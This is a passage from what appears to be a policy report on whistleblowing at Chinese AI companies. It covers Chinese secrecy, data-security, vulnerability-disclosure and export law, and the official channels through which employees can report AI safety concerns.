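Meta's approach is harsher in that a non-disparagement agreement can forbid true criticism, whereas Alibaba accused Zhou of spreading false information, which she could dispute. Article 25 would make it hard for a Chinese employer to copy the fixed payment for each breach. However, Wynn-Williams could at least read her agreement before signing it, while the ten Alibaba employees may not have expected to lose their jobs for passing on a colleague's story.

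Graders who look only for non-disparagement clauses would catch Meta but miss Alibaba, so they should also read a company's disciplinary rules for offences such as "harming the company's image". They should check whether those rules exempt good-faith reports.

Alibaba's case counts for less under the institute's guidance because it is old, but its age doesn't show that Alibaba has reformed. A later change to the rules under which Alibaba dismissed Zhou would be better evidence.

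### No record at DeepSeek and Z.ai

The institute's entries for DeepSeek and Z.ai may be empty because staff are content and managers deal with their concerns, which is the most favourable explanation. They could also be empty because staff are afraid to speak, platforms have removed their posts, or no journalist has investigated.

Most of the evidence against Western companies comes from courts and the press. In 2025, former Google Cloud director William Huesman filed a complaint in a US federal court, claiming that Google retaliated after he reported his supervisor's misconduct. A DeepMind engineer who had protested against military work brought a British tribunal claim over his dismissal. xAI insiders gave Business Insider documents about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its Grok model.

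Similar disputes in China would be harder to find. Labour arbitration usually leaves no searchable public record, and Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments online since 2021. The institute's account of the Alibaba case cites the *Guardian* and the German broadcaster DW, which covered the scandal because it was so large. Z.ai, which has fewer than 1,000 employees, is much less likely to have a scandal that attracts foreign reporters.

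But a record can be empty without censorship. The institute's entry for Mistral, which operates in a country with a free press, is the same as its entries for DeepSeek and Z.ai. A small or young company may have had few disputes that drew outside attention.

A grader may learn little from the absence of reports, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company with a healthy culture has a 5 percent chance of a serious retaliation case within two years, a company with a bad culture has a 50 percent chance, and the grader initially considers the two cultures equally likely.

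If the press reports 80 percent of such cases, the chance of seeing no report is 96 percent for the healthy company and 60 percent for the bad one. The grader should then put the probability of a healthy culture at:

0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.60) = 62 percent

If the press reports only 10 percent of cases, the chances of seeing no report are 99.5 and 95 percent:

0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.95) = 51 percent

In the second case, the grader has learned almost nothing. DeepSeek and Z.ai are probably closer to this case than to the first, so an empty record should not change their grades much.

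The institute's guidance includes few leaks and no recent retaliation case among its signs of good practice, but a company can meet both by frightening its staff. A grader should give little credit for them without some positive evidence, such as a staff survey or public praise for internal critics.

A grader should search in Chinese before recording that nothing is known. Useful sources include court judgments, the litigation sections of Z.ai's stock exchange filings, and Maimai, a professional networking site where employees post anonymously. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, but several consistent accounts would justify further questions. Former Z.ai employees could say whether their exit agreements contained a non-disparagement clause, but an interviewer would have to protect their identities.

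The companies could supply much better evidence. Z.ai could state whether it uses non-disparagement clauses, publish an anonymous staff survey run by an outside firm, and include the number of whistleblowing reports in its next ESG report. A low number would still need explanation, because staff may not have known about the reporting channel or may not have trusted it.

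## What secrecy and data-security law forbid an employee to reveal

An AI company can release employees from its own confidentiality agreements, but it cannot permit them to reveal state secrets, publish unpatched security flaws or export any controlled technology. A whistleblowing policy that seemed to allow any of these would mislead the employees it was meant to protect. Banning every disclosure that touches on "national security" would be lawful, but it would also block many reports that Chinese law allows.

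Whether a disclosure is legal depends largely on whether the company does classified work and whether the recipient is outside mainland China. An engineer at a company that only sells a chatbot to the public can usually report a safety concern to a manager or a Chinese regulator, but may commit a crime by emailing the same information to a safety institute in London.

### What counts as a state secret

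China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) sets three conditions for a state secret: the matter must have a vital bearing on national security and interests, someone must have identified it as secret "by legal procedures", and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period.

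Article 13 lists the fields that can contain state secrets. They include defence and diplomacy but also economic and social development, science and technology, and anything else that the national secrecy administration designates. AI research could easily fall within these fields, but that alone does not make it secret.

An ordinary AI company has no power to classify information as a state secret. Article 17 of the *Law on Guarding State Secrets* gives that power to central and provincial state bodies at all three levels of secrecy, and to city-level bodies at the lower two (Chinese text in NPC Observer, 2024). These bodies can authorise other organisations to classify. Without that authorisation, a company cannot make an embarrassing test result a state secret by marking it as one, and Article 22 forbids secrecy marks on anything that is not secret.

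The secrecy administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025, help a potential whistleblower more than any other secrecy text. Article 29 bars officials from classifying trade secrets, matters that the public needs to know about widely, and information already lawfully public. Article 34 requires classified documents to carry a visible mark with the classification level, a star, and the duration or the conditions for declassification. If a mark is impractical, the classifying body must give written notice to the people with access.

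A commercial model's failed biosecurity test is therefore very unlikely to be a state secret under these rules if it has no secrecy marking and involves no state customer.

### Classified contracts

Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the revised law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. An AI developer could become one of those companies by building a model for the military, connecting a classified government computer system or analysing classified data.

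Article 41 requires companies to obtain a secrecy qualification for some of this work, including weapons research and the integration of classified systems. Under the State Council's 2024 implementing regulation, the company must normally have existed for at least a year, have had no leak in the past year, and use only Chinese nationals for the classified work. Other classified contracts need no qualification, but the customer must check the company's ability to keep secrets and sign a confidentiality agreement with it.

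A contractor with no authority to classify can also produce new secrets. If its engineers summarise, combine or elaborate on classified material, their document takes on the classification of the original. An evaluation report for a military model may be secret because it restates the military's requirements. But Article 29 of the classification rules also says that work on a classified project should not inherit the classification if it doesn't use classified material in any of these ways. A general finding about the underlying commercial model, recorded separately, might therefore remain reportable.

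Outsiders often cannot tell which companies have such contracts. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, alleging that the company had helped modernise China's military. Z.ai disputed this. Even if the allegation is true, that does not make Z.ai's consumer products classified.

### Staff in secret-bearing posts

Article 43 divides employees in classified posts into three grades according to how much secret information they handle. These employees must pass a review, receive training and sign a secrecy pledge. Under Article 45, they need approval to leave the country.

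When these employees leave the post, Article 46 puts them in a restricted period, during which they cannot take a job or travel abroad in breach of secrecy rules. Neither the law nor the implementing regulation sets a standard length for this period. The organisation decides, so the two-year limit on non-competes does not indicate how long it will last. The duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends. The law provides for compensation when secrecy restrictions harm these employees' lawful interests.

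Article 21 also restricts internal reports. It confines each secret to the people who need it for their work, and anyone else needs approval from the head of the organisation or a delegate. An engineer who sends a copy of a classified file to the company's ethics hotline may break the law even though the file never leaves the company. The engineer should first tell someone with access to the project that there is a problem.

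News reports describe travel limits that extend beyond classified posts. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that the employees held state secrets. A clearer precedent dates from 2018, when, according to the Atlantic Council, China blocked security researchers from foreign hacking competitions that Chinese teams had dominated for years.

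### Unmarked documents and later classification

An employee cannot always find out in advance whether something is secret. The detailed lists of classified subjects circulate only among the organisations that need them, and a list can itself be a state secret. Article 25 of the implementing regulation also requires an organisation that comes across an unlisted matter meeting the law's general test to protect it while awaiting a ruling. The organisation must propose a classification and report the matter within ten working days, and the secrecy administration then has another ten working days to decide.

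Organisations that are unsure whether information is secret can ask the secrecy administration to decide, but neither the law nor the regulation gives an individual employee a procedure for doing so. After a suspected leak, investigators can ask the administration to appraise whether the information was secret. It has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more.

Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, people can be guilty of passing state secrets abroad even if the matter had no secrecy marking, provided they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests.

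In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison, partly over a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. His defenders said the authorities had classified it only after the sale. The case predates the current classification rules, which might have helped him, and it concerned a sale to a foreign company rather than a warning about danger. But someone deciding whether to send an unmarked file abroad could reasonably worry about the case.

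WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) warns that the law's ambiguous definition of what is secret gives the state discretion over whom to prosecute. This is a good reason for caution about disclosures abroad and about anything connected with the military or police, but a much weaker reason for a company to stop its staff from telling a Chinese regulator that a commercial chatbot is dangerous.

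### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a lower category called work secrets. Article 64 covers information that state bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in carrying out their functions, and that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if released. Central bodies define the details for their own sectors, and the implementing regulation provides for disciplinary sanctions against those responsible for serious leaks.

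Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define "work secrets". Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the category applies mainly to government staff. According to CBL Translations, work secrets get less rigorous protection than state secrets because releasing them does less harm.

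Geopolitechs' reading fits the text better for most AI developers. A private company's test results do not become work secrets just because a regulator might find them embarrassing. But the company may receive work secrets from the government, such as an unpublished list of questions for testing chatbots or a police force's plans for a new system. It would probably have to protect these under its contract or the regulator's instructions. An employee can report the company's misconduct to the regulator that supplied the information without revealing it to anyone new.

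### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law of 2021 regulates data rather than secrets. Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The law attaches extra duties to two categories of data.

Important data is data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires regions and ministries to draw up catalogues of it. It also defines core data as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A company that breaks the core-data rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

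An AI company could hold important data if it trains models on detailed maps, hospital records or information from a power grid. An employee who reports that such a model gives dangerous answers need not include any of those records. But sending the training data abroad as proof may break the rules on important data. Regulators can fine a responsible individual up to 1 million yuan for a violation.

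Important data is a less open-ended category than its definition suggests. Under rules the internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company applying for permission to send data abroad need not treat the data as important unless an authority has told the company that it is or has published that classification. The rules govern the company's export procedure and do not give a defence to an employee who leaks data. But they suggest that a company's internal guidance should name its important data rather than tell staff that any safety record might qualify.

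### Foreign courts, police and regulators

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban applies even if the data is not important or secret. In serious cases, the fine is 1 to 5 million yuan, plus 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for each person directly responsible.

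Suppose an employee of Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, learns that the company misled investors about a safety test and wants to send internal emails to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If the emails are on a server in Hangzhou, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires approval from Chinese authorities first. Article 177 of China's Securities Law separately restricts sending documents about securities business out of the country. American law requires Alibaba to let employees report accounting complaints inside the company, but this does not remove either restriction.

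Article 36 probably does not cover a research body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not prosecute or fine anyone. The EU's AI Office is different because it can enforce the AI Act against developers. The article covers only data, so it might also not apply to someone who spoke to a foreign regulator from memory. But relying on this would be unwise, and the criminal law applies to spoken information too.

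### Passing information abroad as a crime

Four offences in China's Criminal Law matter most. The table gives the main prison terms; courts can also impose fines for the trade-secret offences.

| Article | What the person does | Ordinary prison term | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or individual | 5 to 10 years; up to 5 if minor | 10 years to life |
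| 398 | Leaks state secrets to anyone, deliberately or negligently, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| 219 | Infringes trade secrets, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years | 3 to 10 years |
| 219-1 | Illegally supplies trade secrets to a foreign organisation or individual | Up to 5 years | 5 years or more |

Under Article 113, courts can even impose the death penalty for the Article 111 offence if it causes especially grave harm.

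The foreign recipient can be a university, a nonprofit or a newspaper, not only a spy agency or a government. "Foreign" in these articles translates *jingwai* (境外), which generally means outside the mainland's borders and so includes Hong Kong. A Z.ai employee who sends trade secrets to a Hong Kong newspaper is therefore at risk under Article 219-1, even though Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong.

Article 219-1, added in 2021, is the most likely of the four to affect an AI engineer, because it does not require a state secret. Unlike Article 219, it also does not require "serious circumstances". An engineer who sends a confidential failed evaluation to a foreign safety institute without permission may have committed the offence. The company can remove this risk by authorising the disclosure.

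It has no such power over "intelligence" in Article 111. The Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation defines intelligence as information that bears on national security and interests and is either not yet public or should not become public under the relevant rules. The information need not be classified. The implementing regulation of the State Secrets Law provides for official appraisals of both intelligence and state secrets.

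If a test finds that a commercial model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the result is probably not a state secret, because no authority has classified it. But it is unpublished and arguably bears on national security, so if someone sent it abroad, a prosecutor could call it intelligence under Article 111. No known case has applied that article to an AI safety evaluation, and the risk is presumably lower for results about bias or wrong medical advice. Still, a company would be foolish to promise staff that they can safely disclose dangerous capabilities to foreign bodies.

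### Security flaws

China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities apply even to private companies with no government contracts. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), the rules set separate duties for companies that make hardware or software, companies that operate networks, and people who find or publish flaws. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rules as in force.

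Under China's vulnerability disclosure rules, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it promptly, arrange a repair and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* identifies this duty as Article 7(2). The rules encourage other people to report flaws to the maker or to government databases, but do not require them to.

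Article 9 restricts disclosure in several ways:

- People who find flaws must not publish them before the maker has had a chance to fix them. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess it with the maker and report to the industry and public security ministries, which decide.
- They must not exaggerate the danger, and must publish a remedy or precaution together with the flaw.
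- During major national events, they need the public security ministry's approval to publish.
- They must not give undisclosed flaws to anyone overseas except the maker of the product.

The exception for the maker matters because Chinese AI companies use a lot of foreign software. An engineer who finds a flaw in an American programming library can tell its developers directly. China's Foreign Ministry, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), says the rules "explicitly support the direct provision of security vulnerability information" to makers, including foreign ones.

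An incident at Alibaba Cloud shows that officials may expect more than the rules require. In late 2021, one of its engineers reported a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software, to the American foundation that maintains it. Reuters reported that China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the ministry applies to a product's maker, and Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j. A cautious company might conclude that staff should never tell a foreign maker about a flaw before telling the ministry, although the rules do not require that order.

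Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) reported experts' fears that the restrictions would discourage research, even among Chinese citizens living overseas. The reporting duty may also create safety risks. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how reports move through the Chinese system and found that they reach the state's own hackers, who can exploit the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told The Record that collecting unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target for theft by other governments. The Foreign Ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks. Reporting a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is lawful for an employee and compulsory for the maker, but whether it is ethical is less clear because of the safety risks.

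It is unclear how much of AI safety the rules cover. Flaws in AI software clearly count. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes a national database's bulletin on a wave of them in late March, amid official concern about the AI agent OpenClaw. A bug that lets an outsider take over the computer running a model is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but a model's knowledge of toxic chemistry is not. A jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules, falls somewhere between the two. A company would be prudent to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability if it gives attackers access to data or tools.

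### Technology exports

China also controls exports of technology, which can include documents and advice as well as goods. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items and related technical data. Under Article 2, if a Chinese citizen or company gives a controlled item to a foreign person, that counts as an export, even inside China. The commerce ministry separately keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Since 2020 the catalogue has restricted some speech-recognition technology and systems for personalised recommendations. Article 25 of the Data Security Law extends export controls to data in controlled categories.

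These controls do not cover every AI document. Saying that a model failed 40 percent of its safety tests does not let anyone reproduce the model. Unpublished weights, training code or a detailed description of a restricted speech system might be controlled, so anyone sending them would need to check the current lists. The controls matter less where a developer has already released the weights for anyone to download, as all three Chinese companies in the Index have done with major models.

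If a disclosure requires a licence, the company's consent does not replace it. But a whistleblower rarely needs to send the technology itself, and a summary of the danger will usually not require a licence.

### Four cases

In every case in the table, an employee gives information to the press or to someone outside China without the company's permission. The first three cases concern commercial products with no classified customer.

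| Case | A manager | A Chinese regulator | A foreign institute | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safety evaluation | Full results | Results needed to show the danger | Published facts only | A general concern, without confidential results |
| Falsified test results | Full evidence | Full evidence of the falsification | Published facts only | The accusation, at some legal risk, without confidential files |
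| Unpatched security flaw | Full details, at once | Full details | Nothing until the flaw is public, unless the institute made the product | Nothing about the flaw until a fix is available |
| Misuse by a government customer, unclassified | Full evidence that the manager may see under the contract | Evidence of the misuse, to a body with authority over the customer | Published facts only | Published facts only |
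| Misuse by a government customer, classified | Only a manager with access to the project | Only a body entitled to the information | Nothing from the project | Nothing from the project |

Suppose an engineer knows that a new model failed a safety evaluation by giving useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and that the company plans to release it anyway. The engineer can give the complete results to a manager, preferably through a restricted system, because the model's answers are themselves dangerous. The engineer can also give a regulator the information it needs to understand the problem, and the trade-secret exception for reports to state bodies should cover that disclosure. Sending the same report to the UK AI Security Institute would risk prosecution under Article 219-1 and perhaps Article 111. The company could probably authorize sending the institute a summary of ordinary test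 scores, but it should take legal advice before sharing results on weapons. The engineer could tell a Chinese journalist that the testing seemed inadequate, subject to the trade-secret and defamation rules. Giving any confidential detail to a foreign journalist is riskier, because the journalist counts as a foreign recipient.

Suppose managers changed a model's failing scores before submitting them to the internet regulator. An employee can send the original and altered files to that regulator, which already has the false version. A private company's test scores are not state secrets unless they come from classified work, so the secrecy rules do not protect the falsification. Within the company, the employee should report to a manager who had no part in it. If the company also deceived American investors, the employee may want to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Article 36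 bars sending the files without approval. Going to a journalist carries the defamation and trade-secret risks described earlier.

Suppose an engineer finds that a specially written message lets any user read other people's conversations with the company's chatbot. The engineer should tell the security team immediately, since the company's two-day deadline for reporting the flaw to the industry ministry may already be running. If managers conceal the flaw, the engineer can report it to the ministry without waiting for a fix. The engineer could also tell the ministry that the company missed the deadline, without giving details of the flaw to anyone else. Before a fix is released, the engineer cannot tell a foreign safety institute or a journalist about the flaw, however serious the danger to users. Discussing it becomes much safer once the company has released a fix and the flaw is public.

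Suppose a city police bureau bought a model to summarise traffic reports but uses it to identify people who complain about officials. If the contract is unclassified, an employee of the AI company can tell the managers responsible for it and may be able to report illegal conduct to a body that supervises the police. Article 40 of the Data Security Law forbids contractors to pass on government data without authorisation, so the employee's report should describe the misuse and, where possible, leave out the bureau's records. It should also protect the complainants' personal information. The employee can safely discuss public tender documents, because the classification rules exclude information that is already lawfully public.

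If the project is classified, even the fact that the customer uses the model in this way may be secret. The employee can raise the matter only with people who have access to the secret or with an authority entitled to receive it. Neither the State Secrets Law nor its implementing regulation contains an exception for exposing abuse. But the regulation protects and rewards people who report leaks, so someone who reports a whistleblower for leaking may have clearer protection than the whistleblower.

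### How American and European law compares

Like China, the US and Britain punish leaks of classified information. Under the US Espionage Act, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence, and American courts do not recognise a general public-interest defence. Reality Winner, a government contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for sending one classified report to a news site. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence either, and the EU's whistleblowing directive does not override national rules on classified information. An employee of an American AI company with a Pentagon contract would also need to keep the classified part of a complaint from the press.

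Some of the Chinese data rules closely resemble European ones. A 1968 French law restricts giving commercial and technical documents to foreign authorities as evidence. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. China allows two days, but its rule also covers flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The European act has no general ban on telling foreign researchers about flaws.

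The differences are larger for information that a private company holds. Under the main US executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and they cannot classify information to conceal lawbreaking. There are exceptions, such as secrecy orders on private inventions. Chinese rules ban officials from classifying trade secrets, but the list of things that officials must not classify does not mention evidence of illegal conduct. The Chinese offence of supplying "intelligence" abroad also covers unclassified information, which need not come from the government.

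The United States punishes economic espionage with up to 15 years in prison, longer than the ordinary term under China's Article 219-1. But the American offence requires the offender to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, while the Chinese offence covers illegally supplying a trade secret to any foreign organisation or person. US federal law also gives people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. China has a similar exception for reports to state bodies, but it appears only in a ministry measure and does not mention lawyers.

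Hong Kong expanded its own protection of state secrets in 2024, according to Winston & Strawn, but its new ordinance includes a limited public-interest defence. The defence can cover, for instance, revealing a serious threat to public safety, if the disclosure goes no further than necessary and its benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The mainland's State Secrets Law has no such defence, and Hong Kong's would not protect an engineer prosecuted in Beijing or Hangzhou.

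## Official channels for reporting an AI danger

An employee of a Chinese AI company can take a concern to several government bodies, but none lists dangerous model capabilities or broken safety commitments among the matters it accepts. The closest fit is the internet regulator, which began taking reports specifically about AI in June 2026. It would probably accept a report that a public chatbot has weak safeguards, but it has not promised to protect the reporting employee from their employer.

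### The right to report

Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to report officials and state bodies that break the law or neglect their duties, and it forbids retaliation. It does not mention private companies, and Chinese courts do not decide cases on the constitution alone. An engineer could invoke it against a regulator that ignored a warning, but not against Z.ai or DeepSeek. The 2016 provisions that protect and reward people who report official crimes have the same limit, according to Zhong Lun.

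The right to report a company comes from ordinary laws and ministry measures:

- Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report acts that endanger cybersecurity to the internet, telecommunications or police authorities.
- Article 12 of the Data Security Law lets anyone report violations of that law.
- Article 18 of the 2023 generative AI measures lets users report services that break the law or the measures.
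- Article 8 of the Biosecurity Law lets anyone report acts that endanger biosecurity.

None of these articles prohibits an employer from dismissing the person who reported. The first two require the authorities to keep the reporter's identity confidential. Article 15 also requires a department that receives a report outside its responsibilities to pass it promptly to the right one, so an employee does not have to know which office is responsible. But the article does not require anyone to tell the reporter what happened. An employee who hears nothing probably cannot sue the regulator, because Chinese courts generally hear such cases only from people whose own rights are at stake.

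The generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally. The Biosecurity Law has no such limit. An engineer could argue that releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen endangers biosecurity, although no known case has tested the argument.

The Cybersecurity Law changed in January 2026. The Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) lists changes including higher fines, a wider reach abroad and a new Article 20 on AI. In the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to better ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision for AI, but it gives employees no new right to report. Article 47 may reassure employers, since it requires regulators' staff to keep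 confidential any trade secrets they learn.

### Users, companies and employees

Chinese rules cover user complaints about content and companies' reports of their own incidents at length, but they cover employees' reports about their employer much less. A grader who finds a "complaint and reporting channel" in a company's documents should check which of these three kinds of report it is for.

Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to set up and publicise a channel for complaints about information security. Article 15 of the generative AI measures requires providers to do the same for their services and to publish how long a reply will take. Nearly every Chinese chatbot therefore has a complaints button, which a user might use to report that the chatbot gave a child violent material. The button earns no credit as a whistleblowing channel because it does not protect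 staff.

Companies must report incidents whether or not anyone complains. The Future of Life Institute cites Article 14 of the generative AI measures, which requires providers to remove illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities, but notes that the article is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. It also cites similar duties in the 2023 rules on synthetic media. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires providers to tell users and regulators about security defects, vulnerabilities "or other risks" in their products.

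The most detailed duties are in the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is an English translation. The measures define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. They sort incidents into four levels, and companies must report those in the top three.

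Suppose attackers copy the personal data of two million Z.ai users, and the security team finds out at 10 a.m. Z.ai must report the leak because it affects more than a million people. It has until 2 p.m. to tell the Beijing branch of the internet regulator, unless the system is critical infrastructure, which has a one-hour deadline. If the causes are still unclear, the first report can cover only the affected systems, the impact and the steps taken, with the rest due within 24 hours. A full account is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

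If a company causes serious harm by reporting late or falsely, the company and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties. Those who took proper precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. A security engineer therefore has a personal reason to object when a manager wants to hide a breach.

An employee can also report such an incident independently. The measures encourage individuals to report incidents, and they set up a hotline, 12387. The regulator's explanation, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), confirms that individuals as well as companies can use the channels. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* lists a website, email, fax and two WeChat services in addition to the hotline. The measures do not offer individuals a reward, anonymity or protection from retaliation.

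### The channels

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymity | Protection and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet regulator, 12377 | Illegal or harmful online content; 14 kinds of AI problem | No promise in the AI notice | Confidentiality for cybersecurity reports; the AI notice offers no reward |
| Internet regulator, 12387 | Cybersecurity incidents | No promise in the measures | Confidentiality under the Cybersecurity Law; no reward |
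| Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Flaws in software and hardware | No general promise | Confidentiality under the Cybersecurity Law; makers may pay bounties |
| Market regulator, 12315 | False advertising, unfair competition, unsafe products | Yes | Confidentiality; up to 1 million yuan for major violations |
| Securities regulator | Illegal securities and futures activity | Yes | A ban on retaliation; up to 1 million yuan |
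| Labour bureaus, 12333 | Breaches of labour and social security law | Impractical for a personal grievance | Fines for retaliation; small rewards |
| State security, 12339 | Spying and other threats to national security | Yes | Physical protection if in danger; 100,000 yuan or more for the most important reports |

**The internet regulator** handles most AI matters. Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) reproduces the regulator's notice opening an AI section of its 12377 reporting service, part of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Seven of the 14 reporting categories concern content, such as impersonation and mass-produced junk. The other seven concern AI services. They include models that a company has not filed with the regulator as required, unsafe training data, weak security and filtering on AI platforms, and poor safety management of open-source models. The notice is for the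 general public, but an employee can use the same phone line, website or app.

**The industry ministry** mainly seeks reports of software flaws, under the vulnerability rules described in the previous section. It also backs a separate centre, 12321, which takes reports of spam, nuisance calls and problem apps.

**The market regulator** is more useful when a company has made public claims. Under its 2021 reward measures, anonymous reporters can claim a reward if they agree on an identity code and password with the office. *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp* (Li, 2026) describes a July draft of Beijing's local scheme that would keep the maximum reward at 1 million yuan per case and add incentives for tip-offs about food delivery and e-commerce.

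**The securities regulator** now offers insiders the best terms. *“吹哨人”奖励工作规定发布实施* (Zan Xiuli, 2026) describes the final rules that the regulator and the finance ministry issued in January. The rules forbid companies to obstruct insiders by ending or changing their employment contracts. If a listed company or an issuer retaliates, the regulator can treat the retaliation as a defect in that firm's governance and internal controls. People who file reports can check the progress of their case online, but the regulator does not write to them individually.

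The reward is 3 percent of the penalties, up from 1 percent, and a case qualifies once penalties reach 1 million yuan. An insider whose report led to penalties of 20 million yuan would get 600,000 yuan. The maximum reward is 1 million yuan, or about $143,000 according to Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026). The engineer in the earlier examples, who makes 60,000 yuan a month, would earn that in less than 17 months. The regulator pays only after it has collected enough from the offender to cover the reward.

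These rules would help an AI engineer only if the company had misled investors in the mainland market. Alibaba and Z.ai list their shares elsewhere, so misleading statements to their investors are mainly a matter for regulators in Hong Kong or New York. The rules could help DeepSeek's staff if the company goes ahead with a Shanghai listing.

**Labour bureaus** take complaints about matters such as unpaid wages and excessive hours. Simmons & Simmons wrote in 2015 that people must report within two years of the breach, and that Beijing paid only 100 to 5,000 yuan for reports about social security. Labour bureaus have no expertise in AI, so they are relevant mainly when an employer has punished someone for reporting elsewhere.

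**State security authorities** would accept a report that a foreign agent was stealing model weights. An engineer might also argue that a model able to help with a chemical attack threatens national security, but the authorities' hotline is for reporting spying, sabotage and similar acts, not careless testing. The authorities also investigate leaks, so an employee whose report includes classified material can expect to be asked how they obtained it.

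None of these channels guarantees anonymity in practice. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law requires phone and messaging companies to verify their customers' identities, so the authorities can usually trace a call or WeChat message even if the reporter gives no name. For an AI engineer, the greater danger may be that the employer guesses who made the report. If only five people saw the test result it describes, the employer can soon identify the reporter even if the authorities keep the name confidential.

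### How many reports arrive

China publishes monthly figures for reports of illegal and harmful online content. *今年10月全国受理网络举报同比下降9.4%* (Wang, 2026) puts the total for October 2026 at 17.6 million, down 9.4 percent from a year earlier.

| Who received the reports | October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and platforms | 16,308,000 | 92.6% |
| The central reporting centre | 762,000 | 4.3% |
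| Local offices of the internet regulator | 549,000 | 3.1% |

Most of these people were therefore complaining to a company about content. The central reporting centre still received about 24,600 reports a day, on subjects such as pornography, gambling and rumours. A technical warning about a model could easily be overlooked among them.

CIIRC's figures on online reports go back to October 2019, but *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*, a site that collects them, notes that the authorities do not break them down by category or platform. People outside the regulator therefore cannot tell how many reports concerned AI or how many came from employees. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that the regulator's local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators,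 but it does not link these actions to tip-offs.

### A dangerous model or a broken promise

Suppose an engineer's company plans to release a model that gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. The AI section of 12377 is a better place to report this than the 12387 hotline, which is the wrong channel because a failed test has not yet harmed a network or its data. The report fits the 12377 category on weak security and filtering if the company offers the model as a chatbot, or the category on open-source models if it publishes the weights. All three Chinese companies in the Index publish weights, so the open-source category could matter a good deal.

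The engineer might do better to write to the provincial office where the internet regulator handles the model's filing. Public chatbots generally need to file there and submit a security assessment, so its staff should be more used to reading test results than a hotline operator is. That office is in Beijing for Z.ai and in Zhejiang province for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. If the company gave the office false results, the engineer can report a breach of the filing rules without having to show that the capability itself is reportable.

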